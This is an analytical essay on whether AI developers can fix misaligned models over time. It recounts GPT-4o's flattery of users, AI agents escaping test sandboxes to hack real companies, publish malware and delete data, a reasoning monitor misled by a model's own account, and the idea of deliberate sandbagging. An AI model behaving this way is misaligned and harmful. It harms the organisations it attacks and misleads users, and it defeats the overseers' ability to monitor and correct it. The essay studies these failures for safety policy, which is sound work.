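Microsoft fixed its Sydney chatbot after release by limiting the length of conversations, which kept the model out of the long exchanges in which it had misbehaved. People who expect gradual progress to be safe often cite this fix, but it didn't require anyone to understand why the model threatened people.

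### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively. It praised bad business ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated a user for stopping medication. Complaints spread over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

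OpenAI gave a much more specific explanation than Microsoft did. It had added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the model because the other results looked good.

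Hanson's argument relies on customers leaving a supplier whose AI serves them badly. Here, customers' approval had helped to cause the flattery. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in its tests. Some users missed the old model so much that the company brought it back within days. In 2026, flattery was still among the ten known faults that Chen and colleagues' agents tried to reduce.

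### Break-ins during security tests

More serious failures came to light in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Other companies disclosed incidents too.

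Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents that occurred during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted an account.

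Anthropic found the incidents only later, by searching its records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. The company came across those tests in August while gathering records for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. In the seven months between, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also broken into real systems. An alarm in January could have warned Anthropic before it tested either model. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

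### A mistaken diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models' goals. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took these statements as sincere. It also told Congress that the misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for this, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better.

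By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming two faults in the models as well as poor security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic's researchers reached this view by comparing what the models wrote with what they did. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it decided to publish the software, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from 11 to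 88 percent, yet it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. It gave up that route only when told outright in a message that the system was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22 percent of replays.

Opus 4.7 usually accepted that the company was real, but went wrong by assuming that it had permission to access the company's systems. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from 69 to 23 percent, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. Telling the models plainly that the target was real would therefore have helped with Mythos 5 but done little for Opus 4.7, although both came from the same developer and both broke into real systems.

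Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training records but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests training didn't directly reward it. More alignment training reduced it in a test the researchers had kept separate.

The fault has also recurred in later models, though less often. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so they might behave better on the real internet. But if the same rates held there, and the newer models met such situations three times as often, they would cause slightly more incidents than Mythos 5.

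### Repairing a symptom and controlling goals

A developer who stops a behaviour in the situations where people have seen it has repaired a symptom. To control the model's goals, the developer would also have to know what the model was aiming at, well enough to predict how it would act in a situation that nobody had tried.

Microsoft limited conversations, which treated only a symptom. OpenAI came closer to the cause by identifying the training signal that had encouraged flattery, but its main fix was to go back to an older model. A company can do that only while it has an older model without the fault and can manage without the new model's abilities.

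Anthropic isolated its tests more securely and added monitors that can block an action as it happens. These measures would probably have stopped the break-ins whatever the models' goals were, but they don't change those goals. Anthropic also did additional alignment training, which may have changed the goals somewhat. The best evidence that it did is the improvement on the separate test. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell from alignment benchmarks whether training has simply taught models to game them.

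Even with that uncertainty, the record supports Hanson's third premise better than his critics might have expected. These faults all appeared in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies responded within days or weeks of noticing them. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after the 2026 incidents. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults earlier. For example, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to do it in a business exercise. The researcher who imagined many generations of Bobs predicted that failures would grow gradually like this from one generation to the next.

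The details of the incidents are encouraging too. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no aim beyond the assigned task. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible, and it tried to abandon the task eight times before or during its attacks on outside systems. When researchers asked newer models about the reasoning in the old transcripts, the most capable model, Mythos 5.1, was among the most willing to admit that that reasoning was biased.

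But seeing the milder versions of these failures did not prevent the serious ones. Anthropic had published reports describing price-fixing and reckless searches for passwords, yet it had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation or real. It has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. The rate of one fault fell from 80 to 30 percent in the next models, which gives only modest support to the fourth premise, that remedies carry over to stronger systems.

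### Failures that nobody has noticed

These episodes are also a biased sample, since people can only count failures that somebody noticed. Suppose AI systems have 100 faults, of which 80 show up plainly and 20 lead a system to hide what it is doing. If developers notice 90 percent of the plain faults and 10 percent of the hidden ones, they will know of 72 plain faults and two hidden ones. Hidden faults will seem to make up about 3 percent of the total, when they actually make up 20 percent. Better repairs wouldn't correct this impression, because developers can only repair the faults they know about.

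The record also has a gap that better monitoring can't close, because people can study only failures they survived. This is true however close the next failure may be to the first critical try.

Anthropic's wider search reduced the first problem for one type of failure. It began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, so it didn't depend on a model's own account of its actions. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in this stage. The search found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it works on similar cases. But when Anthropic tested a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

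Some faults would leave no such traces. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does somewhat worse than it could across many tasks. A model that did this on safety research would not need to break into anything, and its users might conclude that the research was hard.

Chance also affects which failures people can study. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. If he is right, the difference between the two companies' records is weak evidence of how well either controls its models' goals.

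### Low risk because of limited ability

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic tries to judge what might be missing from this record. The report covers models up to July 15, 2026, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severely wrong goals throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. If a model did have such goals, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company uses Hanson's fourth premise when it treats lessons from older systems as evidence about newer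 ones. Its report lists as a limitation the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

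The reason for the low rating matters because limited capability is only a temporary protection. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1 percent chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nobody stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5 percent.

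METR's doubt about detection is as important as its doubt about safeguards, because developers would want their tests to warn them of such a rise. An auditor might initially put the chance of dangerous goals at 10 percent. If the audit misses such goals four times in five and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8 percent. If it missed them only one time in ten, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1 percent. In a review of an earlier report, from March, METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, because models may detect that they are being tested.

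Capability is rising quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's October review appeared about three months after the date the *Risk Report* covers. At the latest growth rate, the length of task that the best models can finish would have nearly doubled in that time.

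## What companies did with the time while competing

Developers' conduct is direct evidence about the fifth premise, which is that they have the time and the incentive to find and apply remedies. Since 2025, with rivals close behind, leading developers have sometimes cut safety work short and sometimes held back training to do more of it.

### Testing time at OpenAI

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests on a new model from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week two years later, as OpenAI tried to stay ahead of its competitors Google, Meta and xAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's eight sources also described fewer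 resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

OpenAI gave a different reason in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which it updated four days after the report. Reasoning models could gain new abilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests on every model the rules covered and to check those tests from time to time with slower ones, such as trials with human experts or in laboratories.

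Both explanations are probably true. A company that releases six models a year and spends a week testing each still does six weeks of testing, and if the models are similar it can reuse much of the work. But an automated test finds only the fault that somebody wrote it to find. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it had no test for flattery. A longer trial wouldn't have supplied one, but it would have given the company more time to investigate the testers' feeling that something was off.

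Without rivals, OpenAI would probably still have automated much of its testing, but it would have had less reason to release models so often. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it was well ahead of its competitors. But GPT-4 was also a bigger step than most later releases and needed longer testing, so competition can't explain the whole difference between six months and one week.

### The clause about careless rivals

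Under its framework, OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. But it may lower its requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

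OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to protect the world once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. That is a fair argument about misuse, because a criminal refused by one chatbot can turn to another, but a poor one about control of AI goals, because a second badly controlled AI adds a danger of its own. If each of two systems has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10 percent. If OpenAI reads its own condition about overall risk honestly, it should therefore not use the clause in such a case.

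Two companies with this clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But the least careful developer would still set a level that everyone else had to exceed only slightly, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. The clause shows that OpenAI had rivals in mind when it wrote its rules, but not that rivalry ever changed a decision about safeguards.

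### Two pauses in 2026

By contrast, another rule in the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the higher "Critical" level in hacking, until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached that level. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

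OpenAI announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped running its best models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

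The pause was narrower than "halt further development" implies, because smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra that met the new security requirements. The rule also requires OpenAI only to specify its safeguards, so the company could resume quickly if it wrote its standards quickly. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still planning how to extend the framework when Astra arrived.

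Even so, this is evidence for the fifth premise. OpenAI had published the rule sixteen months earlier, and it followed the rule by holding back some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals to agree. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and will keep doing so after the pause ends.

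IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes the second pause, which followed a smaller incident on September 20. An agent learning to search using a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and it reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

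OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening this kind of containment, so the first pause evidently hadn't been enough. After the second pause, the company made a more basic change, publishing new rules for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. Training now takes place offline, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online anyway. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

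The automatic stop is probably the more important of the two, because an order that takes effect in 35 seconds helps little if people need an hour to give it. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm.

Much of the work in both pauses went into containing models rather than learning to control their goals. The only part that clearly counts as learning was at OpenAI, which moved its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first and began applying its alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning.

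The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest models available. A leading company can therefore stop some of its training for a few weeks and remain competitive. But this also makes it doubtful that the pauses gave people much more time.

OpenAI could also have started sooner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that, months before the first break-ins, OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. If that is right, the company had time to make a repair and people who wanted to make it, but waited until there was an accident.

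### Calls to slow down

After the Hugging Face attack, several prominent safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took up the idea in August, telling reporters that people should start building tools to pace development across companies and countries.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked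 computers.

He also explained why he hadn't wanted the pause that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he saw little that researchers could have done with the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models provide plenty of useful evidence, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His view is close to Hanson's advice to wait for concrete systems, but he believes those systems now exist.

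Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. That step would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators could then check a company's training methods as well as its finished models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

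Inspectors make it possible for rivals to believe a company's promise to slow down, though they don't slow the company down themselves. In the economic models, voluntary pacing requires promises that rivals can believe.

The leaders of some of the other large AI companies also called for a slowdown within days, according to Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI later acted on the first step too. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting a pilot with METR and three other research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce).

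OpenAI has addressed the speed of AI development mostly through statements. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports pacing through both government measures and joint action by companies, and promises concrete proposals soon. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

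Amodei has long hoped for this kind of imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Competition could plausibly help this way, and OpenAI's embedded evaluators may be an example. But OpenAI had also just had the industry's worst incident, so it had its own reasons to invite inspectors in.

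Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead this other race, which encourages its rivals to compete in both. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind. Mowshowitz concludes that this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

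### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
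- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

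The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. A company could put all four layers in place and still halve the time between its models, leaving its auditors half as long to examine each one. If the layers work as intended, they will help companies notice faults. That would be useful, since Anthropic recently took seven months to notice one of its own break-ins. But the layers won't by themselves give anyone more time to repair the faults.

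The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would spare the company some pressure from the stock market, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect returns.

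### Fourteen days

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turned the general call into an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their frontier models, submit them to outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. He wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he doesn't think liability alone can make AI safe. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Hanson had counted liability among the ordinary checks that would keep AI developers careful, but Amodei, who heads one of those companies, considers it insufficient.

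The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to make future models more capable. As an experiment, Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version, under which it won't use any model that advances the frontier for capability research in the first 14 days after training. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

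A waiting period slows a company's research by making it use slightly outdated AI. Suppose AI makes research twice as productive every four months. A company whose AI is always 14 days behind gets about 8 percent less done each day than it would with the latest AI, and one that waits 60 to 90 days gets 29 to 40 percent less done. If productivity doubled every month instead, the 14-day wait would reduce output by 27 percent. The same rule therefore slows research more when progress is faster, which is when people most need the time.

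In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide ranges. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay progress by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly low. Research continues in the meantime, so the delayed run can start with better methods.

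The mathematician Olle Häggström calculated a larger total, 84 days, and was still appalled. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an AI that Anthropic can't stop, with a 14-day wait for each generation. He considers the total generous to Anthropic because it assumes that nothing advances during the waits and because fewer than six generations may remain.

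By either estimate, the wait is far shorter than Amodei said was needed. He hoped for an extra year or two, but his company's 14-day wait might add four weeks. Even the law he proposes would add less than half a year, unless the responsible agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

The 14 days may still be more valuable than they seem. The restriction covers only capability research, so safety researchers could work with the best model for two weeks before it starts helping to build the next one. MacAskill hopes each generation will help people control its successor, which requires safety researchers to get that help in time. Two weeks is also about as long as METR needs for one of its shorter evaluations. It is longer than some of OpenAI's testers had in 2025, but much shorter than the six months they had with GPT-4.

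Anthropic's two numbers also provide the nearest thing to a direct measure of the time lost to rivalry. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for a rule that binds everyone, but his company has adopted 14 days on its own, a difference of 46 to 76 days for each new model. Competition may not explain all of the gap, since a company trying out an unfamiliar rule has practical reasons to start small. Häggström also attributes the gap to competition, but objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

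Investors didn't seem to mind the shorter wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors would punish a company for slowing down this little.

Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company that decides for itself has a reason to count as few as possible. The computing power used in training is a poor guide. In Anthropic's December post on measuring capabilities for pacing, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed those frontier models. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which gives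 some support to the limit Lifland's group prefers, a cap on the computing power a company uses for all its research.

### Who gains when the leaders slow down

Critics of pacing suspect it would favor the companies already in the lead. If the leaders agree on a speed limit, they more or less agree to keep their places. Amodei gives critics grounds for this suspicion when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company worth a trillion dollars can also afford auditors and monitoring more easily than a new one can. OpenAI's own leaders list preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition.

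A limit that binds every company tends to keep them in their current order. A rule can avoid this by applying only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's wait does, so that companies that are behind can keep catching up at full speed. But this gives followers an advantage over the leader, which strengthens the objection that slowing down helps less careful rivals.

China is the main worry. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. A legal wait that delayed American companies by three and a half to five months could use up that lead. But it might not, because followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. The leaders' unreleased models may also be further ahead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways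 to hold China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei considers a complete pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, because they think making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. America's lead is far shorter than that, so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

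A company with a lead of a few months can wait a few weeks and stay ahead, so the objection about rivals is weak against what Anthropic has actually done. It is much stronger against a single company or country stopping for years. Häggström is among those who think a company should stop anyway and use the occasion to raise the alarm. With competitors so close, the stop itself might delay the frontier by only a few weeks or months, so most of the benefit would have to come from the alarm.

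### Rivals or incidents

None of these cases isolates the effect of competition, because every frontier developer has rivals. OpenAI's testing time fell as its rivals caught up, but also as it learned to improve models more quickly. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, it had just had a serious incident, a new model had triggered one of the company's own rules, and experts were publicly calling for restraint. Anthropic announced its waiting period after its own models had carried out break-ins, and while its chief executive was trying to influence a law.

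The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than anything else in starting the pauses. The companies had competed closely for years, and both had heard calls for a pause in 2023. But OpenAI first stopped any training for safety reasons within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and it stopped again after an agent got online. Competition didn't prevent the pauses, but it probably kept them short. The best evidence is that Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 60.

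This fits Hanson's prediction that people respond to concrete faults in concrete systems. It also means that companies make time for safety mostly after a visible failure. OpenAI's rule about Critical capabilities is a partial exception, because a test of Astra's capabilities was enough to trigger it. Neither company has an equally definite rule for a model that passes its tests but may have the wrong goals.
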